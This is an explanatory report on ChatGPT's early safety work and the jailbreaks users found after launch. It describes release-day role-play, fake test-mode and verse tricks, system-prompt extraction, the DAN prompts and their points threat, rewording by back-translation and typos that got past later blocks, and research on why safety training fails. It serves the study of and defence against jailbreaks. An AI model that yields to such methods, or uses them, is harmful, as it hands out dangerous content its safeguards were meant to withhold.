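OpenAI had few people to monitor how the public used ChatGPT. Its trust and safety team had barely a dozen members when the chatbot went viral, according to Intelligibberish's *90 OpenAI Employees Told Her the Truth. Here's What They Said* (2026), an unsigned summary of Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025). If the figure is right, there were more than 80,000 users for each team member by the fifth day. The same summary quotes a safety engineer who said that a basic calculator gets more scrutiny than OpenAI's safety measures. The summary does not link the remark to the 2022 launch, and the engineer seems to be expressing frustration more than describing the tests.

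Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director, testified at the 2026 trial that about 200 people work on safety at the company, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. His count includes alignment researchers and people who write policies for the models. The dozen were one team, and OpenAI had other safety researchers in 2022, so comparing the two numbers overstates the growth.

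Hao and Warzel reported that after the launch the safety teams pushed to slow things down and worked on better refusals, but struggled to automate bans for people who repeatedly abused ChatGPT. This was a serious gap because ChatGPT's replies varied from one attempt to the next. The moderation filter could block a piece of text, but without bans a user whose jailbreak failed could reword it and try again. Meanwhile, the product side wanted to build on the chatbot's success. Hao told Hendrix that both camps took the launch as proof they had been right, the product side because it saw the technology's commercial potential and the safety teams because they saw people abusing it in unexpected ways.

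### What is still unknown

OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card for ChatGPT at launch, meaning a document that sets out a model's known risks and how the developer tested for them. The interviews and testimony leave several basic matters open:

- **Testers.** Leike named none of the outside groups and did not say how many there were, or how many employees took part in practice.
- **Time.** There is no figure for the hours spent attacking the model, as opposed to using it. "A few months" refers to beta tests of earlier versions, which may have behaved differently from the one OpenAI released.
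- **Instructions.** It is not known which harms OpenAI asked the red teamers to look for, whether it suggested role-play or other methods to them, or whether they repeated attempts that had failed.
- **Findings.** Agarwal's "certain unwanted outputs" could be a handful of rude jokes or a long list of dangerous instructions. Nor is it known which of them OpenAI fixed before the release.
- **Evaluations.** Schulman gave neither the scores behind "a bit more factual and safe" nor the number of questions, so the difference could have been within the range of chance.
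- **Approval.** Schulman chose the date, but it is unclear whether anyone responsible for safety had to agree to it, or whether the internal safety board reviewed the model.

The missing findings matter most for judging the red teaming. Without them, when a jailbreak appeared in December, outsiders could not tell whether the testers had missed it or had reported it and OpenAI had decided to launch anyway. More or different testers would have helped only if the original testers had missed it.

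## What jailbreaks did users find, and what happened when they were blocked?

By the end of release day, users had found several ways around ChatGPT's refusals, most of which relied on pretence. OpenAI blocked many of the prompts they shared, apparently within days in some cases, and users reworded them until they worked again. The best-known jailbreak, DAN, had reached version 6.0 by 7 February 2023.

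### The first week

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, collected the earliest methods in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, mostly from users' Twitter posts. These users got past refusals on subjects such as making drugs and stealing cars. Some asked the chatbot to play a role, or to write a story in which a character explained what it had refused to explain. Some asked for the answer as a poem or in a babyish internet dialect. Others claimed to be testing or improving the model's safeguards and said they needed to see a bad answer. One user got ChatGPT itself to suggest jailbreaks.

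Some attempts failed. ChatGPT refused a user who said they wanted the information to make a novel accurate, although it complied with others who asked it to write the fiction itself. Some replies were mixed, such as one in which ChatGPT gave steps for starting a car without its key and then said it had only been joking.

Mowshowitz concluded that if a model has a capability, someone will find a way to use it, and that no amount of tuning the model's output will remove it. One day of anecdotes is too little evidence to judge every possible safeguard, but it does show that ChatGPT still had the knowledge it declined to share, and that ordinary users could extract it with little effort. Mowshowitz also saw signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards, because the chatbot had begun to answer fewer questions.

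Around 5 December, another blogger retested the methods, mostly by asking how to start a car without its key. ChatGPT normally responded to this request with a warning that it was illegal and dangerous. The methods fall into four attack classes, each based on one idea.

| Attack class | What the user does | Result on about 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction and acting | Asks for a story, script or performance in which a character gives the forbidden answer | Worked as a dialogue, but not reliably |
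| Claimed test modes | Tells the model it is in a special state, such as a safety test, where its rules do not apply | A short version had stopped working; a longer one still worked |
| Change of form | Asks for the same content as verse, rap, hints or computer code | Worked, but not reliably |
| Persistence | Answers a refusal by insisting, or by reminding the model of the task | Worked |

The first block that can be dated was on the test modes. On 4 December, a user could just tell ChatGPT to switch to an unsafe mode. By the retest, ChatGPT replied that it could not enter any mode other than its default. The blogger then tried a longer prompt built on the same idea, and ChatGPT switched modes.

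Another early trick was to tell the chatbot to ignore its content filter. The blogger got this to work only after three prompts, one of which reminded ChatGPT not to give warnings, and so credited persistence. Users had also claimed that if they deliberately said something false, ChatGPT would reveal forbidden information in correcting them. The blogger ran three versions of one such conversation and got at least as much detail by asking directly. Some of the jailbreaks users shared therefore probably contained parts that had no effect.

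Prompt injection worked too. In five of six attempts, the blogger got ChatGPT to reveal what seemed to be its system prompt. The wording was the same each time, which suggests the text was genuine. According to the text, web browsing was switched off. When users told ChatGPT that browsing was on, it stopped objecting to web requests but made up the results.

One person ran this test and tried each method only a few times. Because ChatGPT's replies varied between attempts, a method that failed on 5 December may have failed by chance rather than because it was blocked. The results for the short test mode are more reliable than most because ChatGPT's new reply addressed that trick specifically.

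### DAN

The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) credits DAN to Walker, a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name to avoid harassment. He began testing ChatGPT's limits almost as soon as a friend told him about it. On a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, people were sharing ways to make the chatbot imitate a computer terminal or discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as a teenage "mean girl". Walker took the idea further with a prompt that cast ChatGPT as a different AI that had broken free of its rules. He told Getahun (2023) for *Breaking ChatGPT* that he had spent about an hour and a half testing it.

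Walker posted the prompt in December under the title "DAN is my new friend", and it rose to the top of the forum. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, dates the breakthrough to 15 December, about two weeks after the launch. The site isn't a strong source, but its date fits the other accounts.

Walker said he wanted to see whether he could get around the restrictions and to show that they "aren't necessarily that strict". While other users were making deliberately evil versions of ChatGPT, he meant his to be neutral, because he thought the restrictions also blocked material that OpenAI should have allowed. ChatGPT's answers as DAN were not always neutral. It blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's murder, equivocated about Hitler and answered a question about torture.

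Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked properly. ChatGPT would take on the character but refuse certain questions, including some about covid-19, and telling it to stay in character did not help. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI had intervened. They changed the wording until the prompt worked again and posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Walker said that at some point they noticed that asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough.

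A Reddit user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0 on 4 February 2023, according to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*. This version added a points game in which the character started with 35 points, lost four each time it refused a question on ethical grounds, and would cease to exist if it ran out. Users could not carry out this threat, but SessionGloomy and many others reported that it brought ChatGPT back into character. A frightened, obedient reply was a plausible way for the model to continue the scene the threat set up. DAN 5.0 spread far beyond the forum.

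By 7 February, users had also posted DAN 6.0 and a shorter version called SAM, for "Simple DAN". Vice's reporters tried the role-play and found that OpenAI seemed to have added more filters. ChatGPT agreed to play DAN, but when they asked for the worst word DAN knew, it declined to be excessively harmful or disrespectful "even as DAN". So the model could accept a persona and still refuse at least some requests.

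The people who wrote these prompts gave fairly mild reasons. SessionGloomy told Getahun that it was "just a fun task", and was curious whether the post would be more popular than other DAN makers' posts. David Blunk, who wrote DAN 3.0, compared it to the fun of breaking things in cyber security. The maker of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he wanted to expose what he saw as ChatGPT's political bias and to show programmers where it failed so they could improve it. Fortune (2023) reported that Alex Albert, a computer science student who wrote many jailbreaks, treated each refusal as a puzzle.

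Those who spoke to Getahun generally agreed that some filters should exist but thought OpenAI's were too strict. They may well have been honest about their motives, but anyone could use a prompt for any purpose once it was public.

### OpenAI's response

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told The Washington Post in December that the company had become much better at responding to feedback and was updating ChatGPT's model every week. That schedule fits the way DAN prompts failed and returned. But OpenAI declined to discuss DAN with the Post or Vice, and it rarely explained how it fixed particular faults. When a prompt stopped working, users could not tell whether OpenAI had retrained the model, changed the system prompt or adjusted a filter. The short test mode failed within about a day, which seems fast for retraining.

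In the interview with Heaven, Agarwal said that OpenAI's staff spent the weeks after the launch looking at the worst examples users had found, assessing each one and discussing how to fix it. Many were jailbreaks. Leike said that some had gone viral on Twitter and that users had reported others quietly.

According to Agarwal, OpenAI added the jailbreaks it found to both its training and testing data. Training on a jailbreak can teach the model to refuse that prompt and similar ones, while testing with it shows whether it still works on a new version. Neither helps against jailbreaks unlike those OpenAI has already seen.

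To find jailbreaks before users did, OpenAI also used adversarial training, in which, as Heaven described it, one chatbot attacks another. The attacking chatbot writes prompts meant to make the other break its usual rules. OpenAI adds the successful prompts to ChatGPT's training data, hoping it will learn to ignore them. A developer can run many more attacks this way than its employees could type, and can do so before releasing a new version. Heaven did not report how many attacks OpenAI ran or how it judged which had succeeded. The method's coverage also depends on how varied the attacking chatbot's prompts are, and one that has learned to write variations on DAN might never ask for a poem.

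Leike was "very optimistic" that targeted adversarial training could help a lot with jailbreaking. He was less sure the problem would ever go away entirely, but thought OpenAI could at least make a lot of jailbreaking much harder.

Outside observers differed on how much this kind of repair could achieve. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that users were helping OpenAI build its guardrails by supplying examples. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told Vice that safety measures added after a model has learned from toxic text are "inherently limited", because what the model has learned is hard to contain. He said developers could instead clean up the text before training, but that this would take far more work and money. The two views are compatible, because users' examples can make a model safer without removing the material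 that the next jailbreak will draw on.

### The number of jailbreaks and the people who shared them

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, made the largest early collection of jailbreak prompts. They gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these, or about 9 per cent, as jailbreaks, relying mainly on how users or the sites had tagged them. Three people then labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks.

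Most people who shared jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. The researchers found 803 user accounts that had posted at least one, and 632 of them had posted only once. But the users behind 28 accounts had each worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most prolific had shared 36 prompts across three Discord servers over 250 days. This user also quickly adapted GPT-3.5 prompts for GPT-4 and Google's chatbot, Bard.

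The collection has few jailbreaks from just after the launch, with fewer than ten from December 2022. Its prompts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit start only in February 2023, and its earliest version of DAN dates from 8 January, though Walker had posted his in December. It also includes only published prompts that others could copy, so it leaves out users who talked ChatGPT out of a refusal in private or posted a screenshot of the conversation on Twitter.

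A later survey gives some idea of how many people try jailbreaks without publishing any. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 28 per cent of the sample, including 168 men and 60 women, said they had deliberately jailbroken a chatbot. The figure depends on what each person counted as a jailbreak, and it describes users well after the launch, when jailbreaking was much better known.

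### The share that used pretence

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, measured how many jailbreaks rely on pretence. They collected 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users shared and voted on jailbreaks, between February and April 2023. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, compared their results and revised the categories until they agreed. They ended up with ten patterns in three broad types, and a prompt could belong to more than one:

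- **Pretending** changes the setting of the conversation but keeps its aim. The user might set up a role-playing game in which the forbidden question comes up as part of the plot. This type included 76 of the 78 prompts, or 97.4 per cent.
- **Privilege escalation** claims a higher level of access, such as a developer's mode, in which the restrictions supposedly do not apply. It appeared in 14 prompts.
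- **Attention shifting** gives the model a different task, such as translating a text or continuing it, so that the forbidden answer comes out along the way. It appeared in five.

More than three-quarters of the prompts used only pretence. Liu and colleagues suggest that pretence is popular because it is easy. Anyone can invent a character, whereas a translation jailbreak requires knowing two languages, and an administrator-mode jailbreak requires some knowledge of computers. Judging by the number of attempts they report for each pattern, 70 of the 78 prompts asked ChatGPT to play a character.

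The 97 per cent figure depends on a broad definition. Besides characters, it covers invented research experiments and prompts that give the model some responsibility. Even so, the researchers may have been too strict with one of the two exceptions, which asks ChatGPT to simulate a developer's mode and could reasonably count as pretence as well. (The other hides the question inside a short computer program and asks ChatGPT to guess the program's output.)

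How they collected the prompts matters more. Prompt-sharing sites favour text that users can copy, paste and reuse with any question. Persona jailbreaks suit this format better than persistence, which takes several turns and depends on the model's last reply. So pretence dominated the jailbreaks shared in early 2023, but it could have made up a much smaller share of everything users tried.

Shen and colleagues' larger collection also suggests that pretence was common, although they did not count it in the same way. They grouped prompts with similar wording and found 131 clusters, which they call "communities". The earliest and most widespread of the large clusters consisted of the original DAN and close variants. Others set up a fictional world, or had ChatGPT give its normal answer and then answer as a second character who always disagreed with the first. When the researchers mapped all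 the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary requests for role-play.

### How often the jailbreaks worked

Both groups tested their prompts by combining them with questions that OpenAI's policies prohibited. Liu and colleagues wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight forbidden uses. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each question five times with every jailbreak, for a total of 31,200 queries, and judged the replies by hand.

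The jailbreaks succeeded 87.2 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and 74.6 per cent on GPT-4, according to the paper's tables. (The text once gives 87.2 per cent for GPT-4, apparently by mistake.) Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 29 per cent of the questions. That figure makes the safeguards look weaker than they were, because nearly all of those answers were about political campaigning or government decisions, uses that OpenAI's policy restricted but neither model ever refused. Of the questions on other topics, GPT-4 answered 5 per cent without a jailbreak and 66 per cent with one. GPT-3.5 answered 83 per cent with one.

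Shen and colleagues ran a larger test. They chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters and combined them with 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 forbidden uses. GPT-4 wrote the questions and the researchers checked them. They ran each combination five times, which gave 107,250 samples per model. A reply counted as a success if it answered the question rather than refusing or only describing the topic. The results for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 included the following.

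| Forbidden use | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 13.3% | 58.7% | 99.3% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| All 13 uses | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

GPT-3.5 refused almost every plainly worded question about fraud, but answered most of them when someone added a jailbreak. Its training had therefore worked well for the kind of request it covered. The model rarely refused questions about political lobbying, even without a jailbreak. Adding one made it slightly less likely to answer on average, because the model stayed in role as some of the characters it was told to play and declined to write campaign emails.

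These rates describe the model without the separate moderation filter that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. When Shen and colleagues checked the replies with OpenAI's public moderation service, the average success rate fell by only about 9 percentage points. The most effective prompt's success rate fell by 43 points from 99.4 per cent, so more than half of its successful answers still got through.

Neither study measures how likely an ordinary user was to succeed. Both started with prompts that people had thought worth sharing, and Jailbreak Chat let users vote on which ones worked. Someone inventing a jailbreak from scratch would fail more often. The researchers also judged whether a reply answered the question, which doesn't show that the answer was correct. Neither study tested the model that OpenAI released in November 2022. Many of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested were newer than the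 March 2023 model they used, so the success rates are better evidence of that model's weaknesses than of what users could do to it in March.

### Why blocking one wording left others open

A block has to detect a jailbreak by some feature of the text, and if that feature is a name or a phrase, users can change it. Developers would rather have the model recognise the underlying idea, for instance that an answer from a fictional character still gives the user the same information. But training on examples doesn't guarantee this. The model may instead learn to refuse prompts that resemble the examples, and a new character in a new story may not resemble them enough.

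The DAN prompts show how quickly users could adapt. Liu and colleagues tried four versions in 200 attempts each. DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times, version 7.0 succeeded 196 times, version 8.6 succeeded 197 times, and version 9.0, from March 2023, succeeded all 200 times. Excluding the two uses that the models never refused, DAN 5.0 succeeded in only 43 of 150 attempts. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI having learned to block older versions. That is plausible, since many users reported success with DAN 5.0 in February, but the researchers did not test it then, so it may have been weaker from the start. They date DAN 5.0 to 25 February, three weeks after SessionGloomy posted it, perhaps because that was when it reached the website.

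Other prompts lasted much longer. Shen and colleagues found five that succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for over 240 days. Prompts in large clusters circulated for 208 days on average, compared with 42 days for those in small clusters. The DAN cluster spanned 276 days in their data, and would span about 300 if it began with Walker's post on 15 December. A prompt can stay online after it stops working, but in the same test the average jailbreak was almost as effective on OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, at 67.1 per cent, as on the March version.

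In November 2023, the average success rate fell to 10.3 per cent. More than 70 per cent of the prompts, including those that had been the most effective, now worked less than a tenth of the time. The model even refused harmless questions, such as what one plus one makes, when the researchers combined them with the blocked prompts. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. The refusals suggest that it reacted to the jailbreak text, whatever the user was asking.

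Shen and colleagues then tested whether the block also covered reworded versions of the jailbreaks. They reworded the prompts automatically by translating them into Chinese and back, having a language model rephrase them, or adding typing errors. These methods required neither a new idea for a jailbreak nor an understanding of why the old one had failed. With errors in 5 per cent of the words, the average success rate rose from 10.3 to 38.8 per cent, about halfway back to its level in March. The best prompt's success rate, which had dropped to 47.7 per cent, rose to 85.7 per cent with errors in a tenth of its words. On average, it took fewer than ten rewordings to exceed the original prompt's reduced success rate.

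The November block was still a large improvement. It stopped most people who copied a prompt from a website, and even after rewording, the average jailbreak worked much less often than before. So if Mowshowitz's first-day verdict meant that safeguards could achieve nothing, it was too pessimistic. But OpenAI took almost a year to achieve this, and three prompts from smaller clusters still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time.

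Those smaller clusters were a problem for any developer that concentrated on viral jailbreaks. When Shen and colleagues tested 129 less popular prompts on the March model, these worked 64.4 per cent of the time on average, only slightly less often than the popular ones. OpenAI also could not train on prompts it had not found, and some users kept theirs hidden. One cluster took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and the researchers found that members had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

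Most jailbreaks resembled ordinary role-play, so blocking a whole class of them would have meant refusing harmless requests too. OpenAI could more easily block a particular DAN prompt than fiction in general, because hardly anyone needed that exact text for a harmless purpose.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) simulates what this turnover might look like day by day, using real user votes on prompts from Jailbreak Chat. In the simulation, one jailbreak grows to dominate the daily sample before another replaces it. The simulation assumes that novices mostly pick prompts with many votes, while experienced users pick those gaining votes fastest. The pattern of use is an estimate, because nobody observed which jailbreaks these people chose.

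Shen and colleagues found some evidence that jailbreaks became more elaborate as developers blocked the simple ones. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt, and the longest appeared in months when OpenAI had released updates. However, longer prompts were not significantly more successful. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) measured the complexity of real conversations in several ways and found that jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations. This held over time and in communities devoted to jailbreaking.

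The study also found that AI assistants had become safer. Together, these results suggest that developers can make progress against jailbreaks by ordinary users, who seem to keep writing prompts of about the same complexity even when their old ones stop working. The results are weaker evidence about specialists, who might build more sophisticated attacks.

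## Why did role-play get past the safety training?

Role-play probably worked because two parts of ChatGPT's training conflicted. OpenAI had trained the model to do what users asked, which includes playing a character, and also to refuse certain requests. Refusal training used far fewer examples than the training behind the model's general abilities, so refusals may not have extended to requests put inside a story. Later experiments on other models support both explanations. They also suggest that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply, and that a persona shifts a model out of the internal state in which it normally refuses.

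### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training, one of which it called competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and most requests let it do all three. In a jailbreak, the user words the request so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or producing very improbable text.

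The other weakness, mismatched generalisation, arises because pre-training covers many more kinds of text than refusal training does. The model can therefore understand and answer requests in forms that refusal training did not cover.

Suppose a publisher trains a chatbot to discuss its detective novels but never to name the murderer. If a reader asks who did it, the chatbot declines. Another reader asks it to play the detective and give the closing speech. In the novels the chatbot learned from, such speeches end with a name, and the request for a speech looks harmless. The chatbot now has competing objectives, because its training to predict text and follow instructions pushes it towards naming the murderer, and only its refusal training pushes it towards stopping.

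A third reader asks the original question in Morse code. The chatbot learned Morse code in pre-training, so it can read the question and reply. But the publisher's trainers wrote all their examples of refusals in ordinary English, so the chatbot may answer as if it had no rule about murderers. This is mismatched generalisation, because the rule fails to apply even though the reader has put no pressure on it.

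The detective's speech may involve both weaknesses. If the trainers only wrote refusals to direct questions, a speech to the suspects would also differ from the examples in the safety training. Wei and colleagues treated DAN as a case of competing objectives, because the prompt gave many instructions about the character and told the model to open its answers with the character's name. But they had not seen OpenAI's training data, so they could not tell whether it lacked refusals of harmful fiction.

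### Tests on three chatbots

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all from the spring of 2023. They used 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's red teaming, so the developers knew of such requests when they trained the models. The researchers combined each request with 30 methods, including some controls, and judged the replies by hand. They counted an on-topic answer as a success even if it was inaccurate.

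To test for competing objectives, the researchers changed one feature of a jailbreak and kept the rest. One method asked the model to begin with an enthusiastic phrase, which would make a refusal read oddly. It worked on 22 per cent of the requests to GPT-4, but only 6 per cent when they replaced the phrase with a plain greeting. Another method banned the usual wording of refusals and worked on 25 per cent of the requests, but it never worked when they reversed its rules to encourage apologies. With 32 requests, these are differences of five and eight successes, so their sizes are uncertain, but both are in the direction the explanation predicts.

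They tested for mismatched generalisation by writing requests in Base64, a standard code that turns data into strings of letters and digits, and asking for replies in the same code. The table compares this method with the most successful persona prompt, which they took from the website Jailbreak Chat.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
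| Persona prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Combining techniques worked better still. A prompt that used Base64 along with instructions about wording, style and format succeeded on 94 per cent of the requests to GPT-4 and 81 per cent of those to Claude. On 317 new requests that both models had refused when asked plainly, it succeeded 93 per cent of the time with GPT-4 and 87 per cent with Claude.

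Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and the persona prompt never worked on it. They say that all role-play attacks on Claude failed, although their results show a 9 per cent success rate for one prompt that invented a developer mode. A developer could therefore block most role-play attacks. But Claude also refused a harmless test request when they placed it inside the role-play prompts, so it seems to have learned to avoid the format more than to judge the request. Other methods still got it to answer all 32 harmful requests.

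### Why a larger model would not be enough

Wei and colleagues argued that making models bigger would not fix either weakness. They attributed one of them, competing objectives, to what training rewards. InstructGPT's RLHF objective, for example, balances raters' preferences against staying close to an earlier version of the model and predicting ordinary text well. A model of any size trained on such a mixture will sometimes sacrifice some safety for the other goals.

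This argument is weaker where it relies on the model being kept close to its earlier version. That version had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and if trainers had already taught it to refuse, staying close to it would help to preserve the refusals. The reward for predicting ordinary text is a better example of a competing objective, because a lawless character in ordinary text rarely breaks off to apologise.

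Wei and colleagues' argument about mismatched generalisation is stronger. Larger models acquire abilities that nobody planned, and each ability can become a new way to phrase a forbidden request. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 91 per cent of the Base64 requests because it could not follow the code. GPT-4 could follow it, and answered a third of the requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a moderation filter that cannot read Base64 will not flag a forbidden request written in it.

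By contrast, the role-play persona prompt worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had also given GPT-4 more safety training, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of training. The result is consistent with the researchers' claim, which was only that scale alone would not be enough.

They acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect, because they could not look inside the models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two weaknesses as a prominent hypothesis and said that the reasons for particular failures were not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea by hypothesizing that attacks a model resists individually may succeed when combined, because the combination is less similar to anything in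 its safety training.

### The chatbot as a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a different explanation. A developer can turn a language model into a chatbot by placing a short script before the conversation, with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The model then produces what that character would plausibly say next. The user's messages become part of the same script, and as the conversation grows they can extend or overwrite the original description. The training data includes novels and screenplays, which give the model many other characters to play.

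On this account, a reader who asks for the detective's closing speech changes whose lines come next, without persuading the publisher's assistant to break its rule. This would explain how a single persona prompt could remove refusals on many unrelated subjects, since the persona's description changes the likely reply to all of them.

Shanahan and colleagues added that a model does not settle on one character in advance. They compared it to a game of twenty questions in which the user asks the chatbot to think of an object. The chatbot never picks one and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Likewise, a conversation usually fits a range of characters, and each new line narrows the range. They therefore rejected the idea that a jailbreak reveals the model's true self. A jailbreak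 shows that the model can produce unpleasant characters, because its training data contained them, but not that one of them was there all along with plans of its own.

The account has an important gap for ChatGPT because Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models before reinforcement learning, and so said little about how firmly RLHF holds a model to the assistant's character. ChatGPT sometimes refused requests even while playing DAN, which would be unexpected if the prompt had simply changed its character. Shen and colleagues also did not find that longer jailbreaks were significantly more successful, as one might expect if a fuller description always produced a more convincing character.

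### The Waluigi effect

A more pessimistic version of the character account became popular in March 2023. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo (2023) conjectured that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The effect is named after Nintendo's Waluigi, a villainous counterpart to the hero Luigi. Nardo called DAN the perfect Waluigi to ChatGPT, and the *Waluigi Effect* entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted the post, describes most jailbreaks as examples of the effect.

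Nardo gave three reasons to expect the effect. Rules tend to appear in texts where someone breaks them, so a description of a strictly obedient assistant also suggests a rebellious one. Specifying a character's traits takes far more information than reversing them once they are set. And stories often pair a hero with an opposite.

Nardo also conjectured that conversations tend to end with the rebel. A polite reply is consistent with both a sincere assistant and a rebel who is pretending, whereas a rebellious reply rules out the sincere one. Commenters objected that politeness is evidence too. Suppose the two characters are equally likely at first, the sincere one is always polite, and the pretender is polite half the time. After *n* polite replies, the probability that the character is a pretender is

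$$P(\text{pretender}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{n}}$$

After ten polite replies this is 1 in 1,025, and the chance of ever seeing a rude reply is only one half, however long the conversation lasts. Other commenters answered that a model can take only a limited amount of text into account, so it eventually loses sight of the earlier polite replies and a switch remains possible. Nardo then conceded that switches to the rebel were not inevitable.

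The evidence in the post is mostly anecdotal. Nardo cited conversations from February 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and stayed hostile, but users had more reason to share those than conversations in which it stopped being hostile. DAN shows that users could get ChatGPT to play a rebellious character, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's training had made this easier. In one sense the training clearly made harmful answers harder to get, since users now needed a jailbreak.

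Training could still make the opposite character easier to call up than an unrelated one, which would be a weaker form of the conjecture. A proper test would compare how much prompting each character needs before and after training. InstructGPT's greater toxicity when told to be offensive is not such a test, because its training to follow instructions explains the result without any opposite character.

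Later writers developed the theory of the Waluigi effect. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* (2023) argues that the effect should not occur for simple properties if the training data contains both the property and its opposite. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the effect could arise in a formal model of a chatbot made up of several personas. A formal model can show that a mechanism is coherent, but showing that ChatGPT worked that way requires measurements.

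### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Researchers with access to a model's weights can compare it before and after safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this with Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, using 330 harmful instructions. At each position in a harmful answer, they measured how much each model's two versions differed in their predictions of the next token. The difference was largest in the first few tokens and much smaller after that, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment.

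Much of the models' safety came from how their replies began. The safety-trained models opened with one of a few standard refusals about 96 per cent of the time. Without safety training, Llama gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of the instructions and Gemma to 85.4 per cent. When the researchers started these models' replies with the first words of an apology, the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 per cent.

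The reason this matters for jailbreaks can be put in a formula. If *x* is the request and *h* a harmful reply, with first token *h₁* and remainder *h₊*, then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{+} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose that before training the two factors are 0.5 and 0.9, so the harmful reply has a probability of 0.45. Training might cut the first factor to 0.001 and leave the second alone. The product is then 0.0009, and the model looks safe. But a prompt that brings the first factor back to 0.5 also brings the whole probability back to 0.45. (These figures are invented.)

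Qi and colleagues tested this by writing the start of the harmful answer themselves. The safety-trained Llama model almost never complied without this help, but it gave harmful replies 42.1 per cent of the time when they supplied the first five tokens and 57.0 per cent when they supplied 40. ChatGPT's users could not write its replies for it, but they could ask for a certain opening, as the DAN prompt did. Refusals usually come at the start of a reply, so a reply that opened in the voice of a boastful rule-breaker was already past that point.

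The researchers suggest that ordinary training produces this weakness because the model gets little practice at breaking off a harmful answer. People don't naturally write examples in which the assistant starts to explain a crime and then stops. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, reinforcement learning seldom produces a harmful beginning to penalise. The researchers therefore made 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer stops partway and a refusal follows, and trained Llama on these along with ordinary requests. When the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the attack's success rate fell from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent, and quality on ordinary tasks dropped only slightly. An attack that appends a computer-generated string to the request still worked 18.4 per cent of the time, down from 36.5. The researchers did not test persona prompts, so it is uncertain how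 much the repair would help against DAN.

More recent work qualifies the word "shallow". *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order in which models saw their training examples and suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method did, including well into the answer, so developers can change how deep safety training goes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful text can become easier to detect from a model's internal state as an answer goes on. The signal was clearest after the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So a model that continues a harmful answer may still carry information that the answer is harmful, but its training has not taught it to use that information to stop.

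### The assistant axis

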